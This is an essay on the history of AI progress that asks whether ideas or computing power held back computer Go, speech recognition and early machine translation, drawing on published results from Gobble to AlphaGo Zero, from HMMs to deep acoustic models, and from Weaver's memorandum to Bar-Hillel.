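Couëtoux and colleagues give two reasons for the neglect of Gobble: it did not search ahead in a tree of moves, and it was much weaker than ordinary Go programs. The neglect was not due to a lack of publicity, since Bouzy and Cazenave's 2001 survey devoted a section to Gobble and called its performance "amazing" for such a simple program. The survey's introduction even overstated Gobble's results, saying it had beaten much more complex programs on small boards.

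### The test in 2003, and whether 1993 could have run it

Two years after the survey, Bouzy tried the method himself, with Helmstetter. *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* describes their two programs, Olga and Oleg, which play random games much as Gobble did. Olga played 7,000 random 9 by 9 games a second on a 2 GHz computer, and Oleg played 10,000. Bouzy and Helmstetter found that Brügmann's simulated annealing was unnecessary, since a fixed amount of randomness worked about as well.

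They also measured what more computation was worth. In matches of 100 games, Oleg played against a copy of itself that used 10,000 random games for each move:

| Random games per move | Average result against the 10,000-game version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | lost by 12.7 points |
| 100,000 | won by 3.2 points |

On the small board, Oleg beat Indigo by an average of 4.9 points and Indigo beat Olga by 1.8, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Bouzy had worked on Indigo, with breaks, for 12 years. In his log of the program, *Backward history of Indigo* (2007), he called it "somewhat amazing" that two programs with so little knowledge could match it. Oleg and Olga were still more than 30 points behind GNU Go, a free program that, like Indigo, relied on human knowledge.

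Brügmann's timings show whether anyone could have done this ten years earlier. He developed Gobble on a PC with a 16 MHz Intel 286 processor, already old by 1993, where several hundred random games took about a minute. On an IBM workstation they took a few seconds. If "several hundred" means 400 and "a few seconds" means four, the speeds were as follows:

| Computer | Random games per second | Time for one move at 10,000 games |
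|---|---|---|
| 286 PC, used in 1993 | about 7 | 25 minutes |
| IBM workstation, 1993 | about 100 | 100 seconds |
| 2 GHz PC, 2003 | 10,000 | 1 second |

A 9 by 9 game takes roughly 40 moves a side, so the match between the 1,000-game and 10,000-game versions would have taken the IBM workstation about five days, and the match against the 100,000-game version about 51 days. These figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the first match was clearly feasible. Brügmann noted that physicists routinely let such calculations run for days or weeks. He used only a few hundred games because he wanted a program that people could play against.

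So researchers in 1993 could have found on their computers that ten times as many random games made a program far stronger on the small board. But tournaments used the full board, where the method played very badly. In 2003 Oleg lost seven full-board games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points, using 50,000 random games to choose each move and about three hours per full-board game. The 1993 workstation would have needed about 12 days per game to play at the same level.

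Bouzy and Helmstetter's last test also shows that more speed would not have helped for long. The score of a random game varies by about 45 points, so an average over 10,000 games has an error of only 0.45 points. Increasing this to 100,000 games removed most of that error, but the program gained only 3.2 points, a tenth of the gap to GNU Go. The remaining mistakes came from the random games themselves, in which players ignore obvious threats, and playing more of them would not have corrected this.

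Bouzy and Helmstetter tried the natural remedy, which was to look further ahead. For each possible move, the program considered every reply, played random games from the resulting positions, and assumed that the opponent would choose the best reply. This made both programs about two points worse, a drop not much larger than the margin of error. Bouzy and Helmstetter blamed noise. If 11 moves are equally good and each estimate has a typical error of one point, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 points too high on average. The program treats the luckiest move as the best, and the error grows when it does this twice, once for the opponent's reply and once for its own move.

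### Tree search and the UCT rule

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, another French researcher, found a way round the problem. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describes a 9 by 9 program called Crazy Stone, which builds its tree gradually, one random game at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree, choosing those with better results more often.
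2. When it runs out of stored positions, it finishes the game with more or less random moves.
3. It adds a new position to the tree where the game left it.
4. It uses the final score to update every stored position that the game passed through.

The program plays more and more of its simulated games from good moves, so it examines them more deeply. It plays fewer from bad moves but never stops testing them, so a move that looks bad at first can recover. Bouzy's earlier tree searches permanently discarded weak-looking moves.

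Coulom also compared ways to score a position from its replies. With 128 random games, using the score of the best-looking reply gave a result 37 points too high, while averaging over all the replies gave one 3.3 points too low. With 262,144 games, the best-looking reply's score was only 0.25 points too high and was more accurate than the average. Crazy Stone therefore starts with the average and moves towards the best reply's score as games accumulate, which avoids the failure that Bouzy and Helmstetter had run into.

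Crazy Stone won 61 percent of its games against the 2005 version of Indigo. Against GNU Go, which used about 22 seconds per game, it won 25 percent when given four minutes per game, 32 percent with eight and 36 percent with 16, so extra computation was useful again. Coulom did not expect searching the whole board to work on a 19 by 19 board.

The same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a simpler rule for sharing out the random games. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, called it UCT. It comes from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who must decide whether to keep playing the machine that has paid best or try the others a little more. At each position the program picks the move with the highest score:

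score = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here w is the number of games won after the move, n is the number of games that tried it, and N is the number of games that have passed through the position. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the program has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári allow the second term of this basic form to have a different weight inside a tree.

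Suppose a position has two possible moves and 100 games have passed through it. Move A led to wins in 60 of 80 games, and move B in 11 of 20.

| | Share won | Bonus for uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Move B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.23 |

A has won more often, but the program tries B next because 20 games are weak evidence of how good B is. If B then loses four games in a row, its score drops to 1.08 and the program goes back to A. The logarithm makes the bonus grow slowly, so the program keeps returning to B, but less and less often.

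Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of games grows. They also compared UCT with plain random sampling on artificial games. As computation increased, plain sampling's error rate fell at first and then levelled off while still substantial, whereas UCT's kept falling. Oleg's small gain from 100,000 games fits the pattern for plain sampling.

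The main limit on 9 by 9 Go in the years before 2006 was therefore a lack of ideas. Computers had become fast enough to make the new method convincing, but a slower demonstration would have been possible much earlier. If a 1993 workstation was 100 times slower than Coulom's computer, four minutes per game would have become almost seven hours, and 100 games would have taken about a month. The workstation was probably somewhat slower than that. Computing power mattered more on the full board, where the method might have looked useless on 1993 machines even if somebody had thought of it.

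### The second plateau

Within a few years the new programs were competing with professionals. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) reports that in 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in a 9 by 9 game without a handicap. On the full board, Crazy Stone later beat a leading professional with a four-stone handicap, whereas the programs of 2000 could not beat students even with nine stones. But Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on Fuego, also wrote that progress had slowed.

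In 2013 Shih-Chieh Huang, who later helped build DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Müller looked for the reason. Their paper, *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested ten leading programs on 9 by 9 positions designed to be easy for people but hard to judge from random games.

In one set of positions, White had already won, with two groups of stones that were both safe if White played sensibly. In a random game, White often plays badly and loses one of them. If each group survives 60 percent of the random games, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, so the program rates White as losing. This happened in a real game in Barcelona in 2010. The professional playing White had effectively won by move 12, but 30 moves later Fuego still estimated its own chance of winning at about 50 percent.

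Huang and Müller then increased the number of random games for each move from 1,000 to 128,000, but most programs still misjudged more than half of these positions, and Fuego did not recognise any of them as clearly lost for Black. Most programs did much better when the researchers added stones to make one of the two groups completely secure.

The other set tested seki, in which two opposing groups share empty points and whoever plays there first loses their own group. The right move is often to leave those points alone, but random players play there anyway. Most programs improved only slightly with more computation. Zen, whose slow random games used a lot of Go knowledge, solved all 33 positions, while Fuego, whose random games had no knowledge of seki, failed about half.

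Searching deeper would eventually correct such errors, but it takes much more computation. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's artificial games, the number of random games needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of possible lines of play. At that rate, if a position offers only five reasonable moves at each turn, 128 times more computation lets the program look about six moves further ahead, and playing out two separate fights can easily take more than that.

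Better knowledge inside the random games therefore helped more than extra speed. Couëtoux and colleagues similarly consider the choice of moves in the random games and the use of Go knowledge in the tree much more important on the large board than the slot-machine formula. Fotland had been partly right in that the programs did need to know more about Go. But most of that knowledge still came from people writing it by hand or fitting simple formulas to game records.

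### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo replaced that knowledge with deep neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it in three stages:

1. A 13-layer convolutional network learned to predict the moves of strong players from 30 million positions in games on an internet Go server. It predicted 57.0 percent of moves correctly, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system.
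2. A copy of this "policy network" played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to win more often. It then beat the original network in more than 80 percent of their games.
3. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions from games that the improved network had played against itself.

Each of those 30 million positions came from a different game, because the value network had memorised the results when the researchers trained it on every position in the human games. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Training on the self-play positions gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234.

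During a game AlphaGo still searches a tree, but it gives each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. A move that the network rates at 40 percent starts with a bonus 40 times larger than one rated at 1 percent, so the program spends little time on bad moves. It scores a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. The value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation. This gave Go programs a fast way to score positions, which chess programs had always had.

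AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Silver and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, which helps separate the causes of its strength. The improved policy network, playing its first choice without looking ahead, won 85 percent of games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. AlphaGo without simulated games also beat every other program. The version with both the value network and simulated games won at least 95 percent of games against versions with only one.

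Adding hardware to AlphaGo helped less. The ordinary version ran on 48 processors and eight graphics cards, and a larger one used 1,202 processors and 176 cards. With 22 times as many cards, the larger version won 77 percent of games against the ordinary one, a gain of about 210 Elo points. But the method still needed graphics cards, because choosing a move with the policy network took three milliseconds, 1,500 times longer than with the simple formula used in fast simulated games.

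Ideas were again the main constraint in the years just before AlphaGo, though the most important one came from outside Go. Neural networks had learned Go before, but deep convolutional networks became a standard tool only after AlexNet. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. Data was not the obstacle, because people had been playing on Go servers for years and other groups had already trained networks on expert moves. One such network won only 11 percent of its games against the program Pachi. AlphaGo added a more accurate network and a great deal of self-play, which made computing power the next constraint.

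### Were human games or huge computers necessary?

DeepMind tested whether a Go program needed human games by training one without them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this program, AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules and began with random moves. It used one network both to choose moves and to predict the winner, and it did not simulate random games. The program repeatedly played itself, searching before every move, and the network learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

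After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's neural network chips, while its opponent used 48.

The researchers also trained an identical network to copy human moves. At first this network was stronger, and it remained better at predicting what professionals would play. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. This is not quite a fair test of human data, since the copying network had no chance to improve by self-play. A closer comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same methods as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. These are the ratings from DeepMind's internal tournament:

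| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

Master was 1,119 points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, although both learned from people, so most of the gain came from other changes. The researchers measured two of these changes by training different networks on the same games. Using a residual network, a newer design, added more than 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. Without the tree search, the program was more than 2,000 points weaker (last row), so the ideas of 2006 were still essential.

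Human games were therefore useful, but computation could replace them. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move during training. If an average game lasted 200 moves, its 4.9 million games add up to about 12 years of play, so DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at once to finish in three days. Few organisations could have repeated that in 2017, while anyone with a large collection of game records could at least have trained a network to copy human players.

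KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu built on the same self-play approach, reached superhuman strength with a small fraction of DeepMind's computing power, largely through better training methods. DeepMind had therefore needed enormous computers in 2017 partly for lack of ideas about how to train efficiently. Even so, someone who knew the whole method in 1993 could have used Brügmann's workstation to play out random games and search a small tree, but not to train the network.

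## Why did speech recognition stop improving in the 2000s?

Around 1990, speech researchers put small neural networks into working recognisers and got respectable results. But they spent most of the 2000s refining a rival method that had almost stopped improving, and returned to neural networks only after 2009.

### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had chaired a committee that harshly criticised machine translation, tried to close the field down with a published letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" A short Japanese review that borrows the title, *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), summarises his argument. On a noisy train, native speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners can't, because the native speakers fill in from memory what they don't hear. Pierce concluded that no machine could transcribe ordinary speech unless it knew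 as much about the language as a native speaker and was about as intelligent.

He also attacked the researchers' motives. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote. He accepted that machines could recognise small vocabularies with about 95 percent accuracy, but saw no economic use for that. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work and resumed it several years later, when Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, took it up.

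Pierce was right that listeners guess much of what they hear, but wrong to assume that only something like human intelligence could supply the guesses. Nobody in 1969 knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe with cruder knowledge. In the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began to find out by counting word sequences in large amounts of text.

### How a statistical recogniser works

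The IBM approach treats recognition as a search for the most probable words, given the sound. Most recognisers built between the 1980s and 2010 worked roughly like this:

1. The program cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each slice with a few dozen numbers.
2. An acoustic model estimates how likely each speech sound, or phone, is to produce such a slice. It divides a phone into three stages, called states, and usually describes each state with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves.
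3. A pronunciation model lists the phones in each word. "One", for example, is w, ah, n.
4. A language model estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it.
5. A search program looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of P(sound | W) × P(W).

The states and the rules for moving between them form a hidden Markov model. The states are hidden because the program receives only the sound and has to infer them. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one.

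Suppose someone says "a bowl of ice cream", and the sounds fit "I scream" slightly better, by 3 to 2. If "ice cream" is 1,000 times more common after "a bowl of", multiplying the two ratios still favours "ice cream" by about 670 to 1. The language model, which supplies the second ratio, is a crude substitute for the knowledge of English that Pierce thought a machine would need.

Training needs recordings and transcripts, but nobody has to mark which slice belongs to which state. The program starts with a rough guess, uses it to assign slices to states, re-estimates the bell curves from those assignments, and repeats. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls this training method the biggest single advance in the field's history.

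DARPA made the statistical approach standard in the United States through a series of shared tests. These moved from naval-style database queries in the 1980s (Resource Management) to newspaper text read aloud in the early 1990s, then to news broadcasts and telephone conversations from 1996 (Ellis 1998, *Speech Recognition at ICSI*). Competing groups received the same training recordings and ran their systems on new ones each year. The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

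Systems that learned from data did better on the tests than those that relied on linguists' rules. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, writes that extra training speech almost always reduced errors, and quotes the field's slogan, "There's no data like more data". Two organisations, one American and one European, were founded in the 1990s to collect and distribute speech data.

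### The plateau

Speech recognition improved quickly on tests in the 1990s. Cambridge University's system had the best result on broadcast news in both 1996 and 1997, and its error rate fell from 27 to 16 percent. The 1997 test was easier, but Ellis reports that the 1997 system had an error rate of 22 percent on the 1996 recordings, which is still a large improvement for one year.

Telephone conversations were much harder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested systems on Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between strangers. In NIST's 2000 test the best system, again from Cambridge, got 19.3 percent of the words wrong on Switchboard calls. Eleven years later, Microsoft researchers compared their new system with a strong conventional one that had trained on 2,000 hours of speech and made several passes over each recording. According to Hinton and colleagues,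 the conventional system got 17.1 percent wrong on the same calls. Some conventional systems may have done a little better, but the gain over the decade was small, given that the field had far more data and much faster computers.

People were also still much better than machines at recognizing speech. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the two on six speech collections and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on speech read clearly in quiet conditions.

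### A field tuned to one method

One explanation is that the field suppressed new ideas by rewarding only lower error rates, as Bourlard (1995) argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any substantially different method would do worse at first. The field was therefore stuck in a local minimum, a problem many people also blamed for the failure of neural networks, and researchers could see no small change that would improve results. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) made the case at greater length under the same title.

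Bourlard and Morgan had an interest in the question, because they had developed the main alternative, a hybrid of a neural network and a hidden Markov model. The hybrid keeps the rest of the recogniser and replaces the Gaussian mixtures with a network. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, describe how it works. A network estimates P(q | x), the probability of phone q given sound x, while the search needs the reverse, P(x | q). By Bayes' rule,

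P(x | q) = P(q | x) × P(x) / P(q)

P(x) is the same for every phone, so the recogniser can ignore it. The recogniser divides the network's output by P(q), how common the phone is, and passes the result to the search. Without this division, it would count a phone's rarity twice, because the language and pronunciation models already account for it.

Hybrids had real advantages. Their networks looked at nine slices at a time, and the whole design was simple. But they did badly in the contest that mattered. Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, gives the results of that year's evaluation, which had two test sets:

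| System | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSI (Gaussian) | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| IBM (Gaussian) | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| Cambridge (Gaussian) | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| SPRACH (neural hybrid) | 21.7% | 20.0% |

SPRACH was a group of European and American laboratories, including Ellis's. Anyone who chose methods by this table would have dropped neural networks, and most groups did. Bourlard's argument doesn't show that the hybrids would have caught up, because a bad method also starts with a high error rate.

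Later work did support him on one point, that the field had tuned other parts of the recogniser to suit Gaussian mixtures. Simple Gaussian mixtures need input numbers that are nearly independent of one another, so researchers transformed the sound to make them so. Neural networks do not need this. Hinton and colleagues report that the phone error rate of deep networks was 1.7 percentage points lower when they received a less processed version of the sound. Hybrids that used the standard input in the 1990s were therefore using a representation designed for Gaussian mixtures.

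In 1998 Ellis made a related complaint about judging systems only by word error rate. Researchers, he argued, could improve their scores with a better language model and hide how badly their systems recognised individual speech sounds, or phones. He called grammar a crutch and wanted the field to work on recognising phones first.

### Size matters

The hybrid's supporters also suspected that their networks were too small. At the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, tested this on broadcast news. Their networks had one hidden layer, nine slices of sound as input, and one output for each of 54 phones. They varied two things:

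- the hidden layer had 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 units
- the training set had 9.25, 18.5, 37 or 74 hours of speech

That made 16 networks. Robinson and colleagues report that error fell substantially over the whole range when both grew together, from about 44 percent to about 32 or 33 in their plot. The Berkeley group then doubled both once more. Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, lists three steps in that growth, on networks with a different form of sound input. The last column gives the error rate when the network shared the work with a recurrent network from Cambridge:

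| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Error alone | Error combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

These rates are higher than those in the evaluation because the group used a fast, rough search for its experiments. The last step also overstates the effect of size, because the group trained the largest network on more accurate labels, which it had made by relabeling the speech with earlier networks.

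Ellis and Morgan saw signs of diminishing returns for the largest systems. For a fixed training time, they got the best results with about 25 training examples per weight. AlexNet, by contrast, had about 50 weights per training image in 2012. Ellis and Morgan's rule made sense when training time was limited, but following it would have led people away from the very large networks that later worked best.

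They had varied the width of the network and the amount of speech, but kept one hidden layer and 54 outputs. The rival Gaussian systems modelled each phone separately for different neighbouring phones, since the "t" in "stop" differs from the "t" in "tea", and so used thousands of states. Robinson and colleagues had found that their networks worked best with few states. That was probably true for networks of their size, but it turned out not to hold for larger ones.

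### How many hours would be enough?

Moore asked how much speech it would take to match a human listener if the existing methods stayed the same. He used results from Lori Lamel's group in France, which had trained one recogniser on growing amounts of broadcast news:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% |
| 17 | 25.2% |
| 28 | 24.3% |
| 76 | 22.4% |
| 140 | 21.0% |

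Each doubling of the data lowers the error rate by about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, removing the last 21 points would take 16 more doublings, to about 9 million hours of speech. From these and similar results, Moore estimated that an error rate near zero would take 3 to 10 million hours. A later set of results from the same group gave an estimate of 600,000 to 800,000 hours.

Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong. He concluded that more data would not be enough and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour of speech.

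The extrapolation depends heavily on which points are used. In the later results, error fell from 33.3 percent with one hour of carefully transcribed speech to 20.7 with 33 hours and 18.0 with 123. On a logarithmic scale of hours, a line through the first and last points reaches zero at about 35,000 hours, while a line through the last two reaches it at about 800,000. Either way, the current method needed far more speech than anyone had, and Moore's advice did not depend on the exact number.

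### The switch to deep networks

The first sign of a better method came in phone recognition on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks with up to eight hidden layers, using the layer-by-layer pretraining that had revived interest in neural networks. The networks took 11 slices of sound as input and classified them into 183 phone states. The best one set a record in 2009 with a phone error rate of 23.0 percent on sentences from 24 speakers who were not in the training data.

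A lead of 1.4 points over the previous best was weak evidence on such a small test. In Hinton and colleagues' later table of TIMIT results, a Gaussian system using the best techniques from large-vocabulary work had an error rate of 21.7 percent. A deep network of the same basic kind as Mohamed's had reached 22.4 percent by then, and did better than the Gaussian system only with less processed sound input, at 20.7 percent. According to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013), Microsoft's researchers took an interest partly because the network made very different mistakes from their own best system.

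Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Toronto then tried deep networks on real voice searches from mobile phones, training them on 24 hours of speech. They gave the network an output for each of 761 context-dependent states instead of one for each speech sound, which proved crucial. The network got 69.6 percent of sentences completely right, against 63.8 percent for a strong Gaussian system.

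The decisive result came in 2011, when Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft applied the same method to Switchboard. They trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 outputs on 309 hours of calls. On a NIST test set from 2003, its word error rate was 18.5 percent, against 27.4 percent for a Gaussian system trained on the same speech. It also matched a combination of conventional systems trained on 2,000 hours.

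As a control, they also trained a network with one very wide hidden layer and the same number of weights as the seven-layer network, about 45 million. It got 22.4 percent of words wrong on the calls from 2000, compared with 17.1 percent for the seven-layer network, so depth helped a great deal with compute and data nearly equal. The wide network did slightly better than the Gaussian system trained on the same speech, which got 23.6 percent wrong.

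Pretraining mattered less than its inventors expected. On Switchboard it reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. In the voice-search work, another 24 hours of unlabelled speech for pretraining raised accuracy only from 69.6 to 69.8 percent, while the same amount of labelled speech raised it to 71.7 percent.

In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint account of why the earlier hybrids had failed. Hinton and colleagues say that neither the hardware nor the learning methods of the early 1990s could train networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of data, and that the gain from a single hidden layer was too small to challenge Gaussian mixtures. Deng and colleagues also point to the much larger output layer of the newer systems. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, a large set of experiments from 2014,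 describes the new systems in its introduction as very similar to the old hybrids, but with more computing power, more speech data and better optimisation.

The new networks produced probabilities for the same states as the Gaussian mixtures, so companies could replace the mixtures and keep the rest of their recognisers. Google trained one network on 5,870 hours of speech from its voice-input service. It got 12.3 percent of words wrong, compared with 16.0 percent for Google's existing system, which had been trained on much more speech.

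### Moore's hours and later systems

Google's 5,870 hours were about a hundredth of Moore's lowest estimate. If conventional systems gained about 1.3 points per doubling of data on Switchboard, as they did on broadcast news, a Gaussian system would have needed roughly 100 times as much data to match the deep network's 8.9-point gain. The deep network was a change of approach, which Moore had called for.

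OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, which is within the range Moore had calculated from the later results. About two-thirds of it was English. Whisper still made many mistakes on telephone calls, so errors had not fallen to zero as his straight line implied, but by then many developers preferred huge amounts of loosely transcribed speech to small amounts of carefully transcribed speech.

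In 2017 Microsoft reached an error rate of about 5 percent on the Switchboard phone calls from NIST's 2000 test, roughly the rate Microsoft measured for professional transcribers. By mid-2025 the best openly available models averaged under 6 percent on a mix of English recordings that included audiobooks, meetings and company earnings calls.

### What could 1999 hardware have trained?

The Berkeley group's largest run shows how much computing power a speech laboratory could get in the late 1990s. Robinson and colleagues put it at about 10¹⁵ weight updates over 21 days on special-purpose hardware, or about 550 million a second. The digit-recognition network that Cireşan and colleagues trained on a gaming card in 2010 needed about as many updates in total.

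The work in one pass through the training speech is the number of weights times the number of slices. At the Berkeley machine's speed, and with 100 slices a second, the networks of 2009 to 2012 would have taken roughly this long for each pass:

| Network | Hours of speech | Weights | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, four layers of 1,024 units | 3 | 3.7 million | 2 hours |
| Voice search, five layers of 2,048 | 24 | 19 million | 3.5 days |
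| Switchboard, seven layers of 2,048 | 309 | 45 million | 3.5 months |
| Google voice input, four layers of 2,560 | 5,870 | 41 million | 5 years |

Training usually takes a dozen or more passes through the data. A hundred passes with the TIMIT network would have taken just over a week. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests, that network had an error rate of 23.5 percent, better than any result published on that test before 2009. It needed pretraining to reach that rate, which adds more passes, but a six-layer network with random starting weights later reached 23.4 percent. Training a network like the voice-search one would have taken about six weeks, with less speech than the Berkeley group already had. Memory might have been an obstacle, since it limited the size of the recurrent networks that the Cambridge group trained on other special hardware.

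In 1999, researchers could therefore have trained a deep network that beat the Gaussian systems on a small test, but nobody did. The main constraint on that first demonstration was ideas, including the belief that one hidden layer and a few dozen outputs were enough. Slow computers contributed to this belief because testing it took so long. Ellis's group trained scores of networks in six months, and because each of the largest took up to three weeks, it would not have had time to try different depths, output layers and inputs as well.

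Lack of compute held back the recognition of telephone conversations. Researchers already had the Switchboard calls, which had been a standard test since 1996, but training the 2011 network on them for a dozen passes would have taken the Berkeley machine more than three years. The graphics card that Mohamed and colleagues used was several dozen times faster, which cut the time to weeks.

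## Why did machine translation disappoint for decades?

In 1966, after people had been working on machine translation for about 15 years, a committee told the US government that a useful system was not in sight. Most of the researchers blamed the lack of success on missing knowledge about language. The committee's chair, John Pierce, helped to end research in the field, and in 1969 he attacked speech recognition too.

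### Translation as code-breaking

In *Translation* (1949), Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested that computers could treat translation as a kind of code-breaking. He sent the memorandum to some 200 acquaintances. He had written earlier to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a Russian article was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to look hopeful.

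As evidence, Weaver told a story about a mathematician who deciphered a coded message without knowing that it was in Turkish. The story supports his idea less than he thought, because the mathematician recovered the Turkish text but did not translate it. According to Hutchins (1999), researchers soon recognised the argument from cryptography as a fallacy.

Other parts of Weaver's memorandum have lasted better. He proposed that the computer resolve ambiguous words, such as "fast", which can mean rapid or motionless, by examining N words on either side. He asked how large N must be to give the right meaning in most cases. He thought perfect translation was almost certainly unattainable, but that a method with a known error rate was possible. He wanted statistical studies of meaning to come first.

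He was too optimistic about computers. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows four million two-word combinations, which he thought a modern computer could handle. Five years later the drum memory of the IBM 701, one of the most powerful machines available, held about 40,000 characters. A list of four million word pairs would have needed roughly a thousand times as much storage.

### Six rules and 250 words

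In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University used a 701 to translate more than 60 Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the program worked. It had a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and six rules. To translate *ugla*, "of angle", it went through these steps:

1. It searched the dictionary for the longest match, and so split the word into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*.
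2. The stem had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code that told the program to check the ending.
3. A code on *-a* selected "angle".
4. The ending had its own translation, "of", which the program moved in front of the noun.

The English was idiomatic because the task was so narrow. No Russian entry had more than two English equivalents, and the rules checked only neighbouring words. The test sentences included no questions or negatives, and none had more than one clause. Most were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns. For the roughly 20 others, which the newspapers liked best, the team had written dictionary entries to suit them.

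The organisers' promise of success within a few years helped attract money. Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, officially from the National Science Foundation but actually from the Central Intelligence Agency. After a few months its researchers abandoned the method they had demonstrated. By 1958 the United States was spending about $1.5 million a year on machine translation and employing about 150 people, full or part time.

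Hutchins (1995), in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, says that small memories, slow storage and the lack of high-level programming languages restricted machine translation research. He thinks it mattered even more that linguists had little to offer, because few of them studied syntax and American scholars mostly ignored meaning.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, was by his own account probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he argued that the field's main goal was out of reach. His example is a story about a child who has been looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

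A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. When "The box was in the pen" refers to a toy box, readers choose the second meaning at once because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Weaver's method of examining the neighbouring words does not supply this knowledge. A rule that chose the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

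Colleagues answered that a programmer could give the machine the missing facts. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". The machine would also have to draw conclusions from the facts. A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine reason in this way.

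The argument depends on how often such sentences occur, and Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea. He accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But a translation service that promised the quality of a good human translator would still need an editor to catch the exceptions. He therefore recommended services in which people corrected the machine's output, and thought these could soon be practical.

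He also warned against measuring progress by the number of easy problems solved. If the words in a 20-word Russian sentence have two English equivalents each on average, the sentence can have tens of thousands of possible versions. A program that cuts these to about 80 eliminates nearly all of them but leaves the hard choices unresolved.

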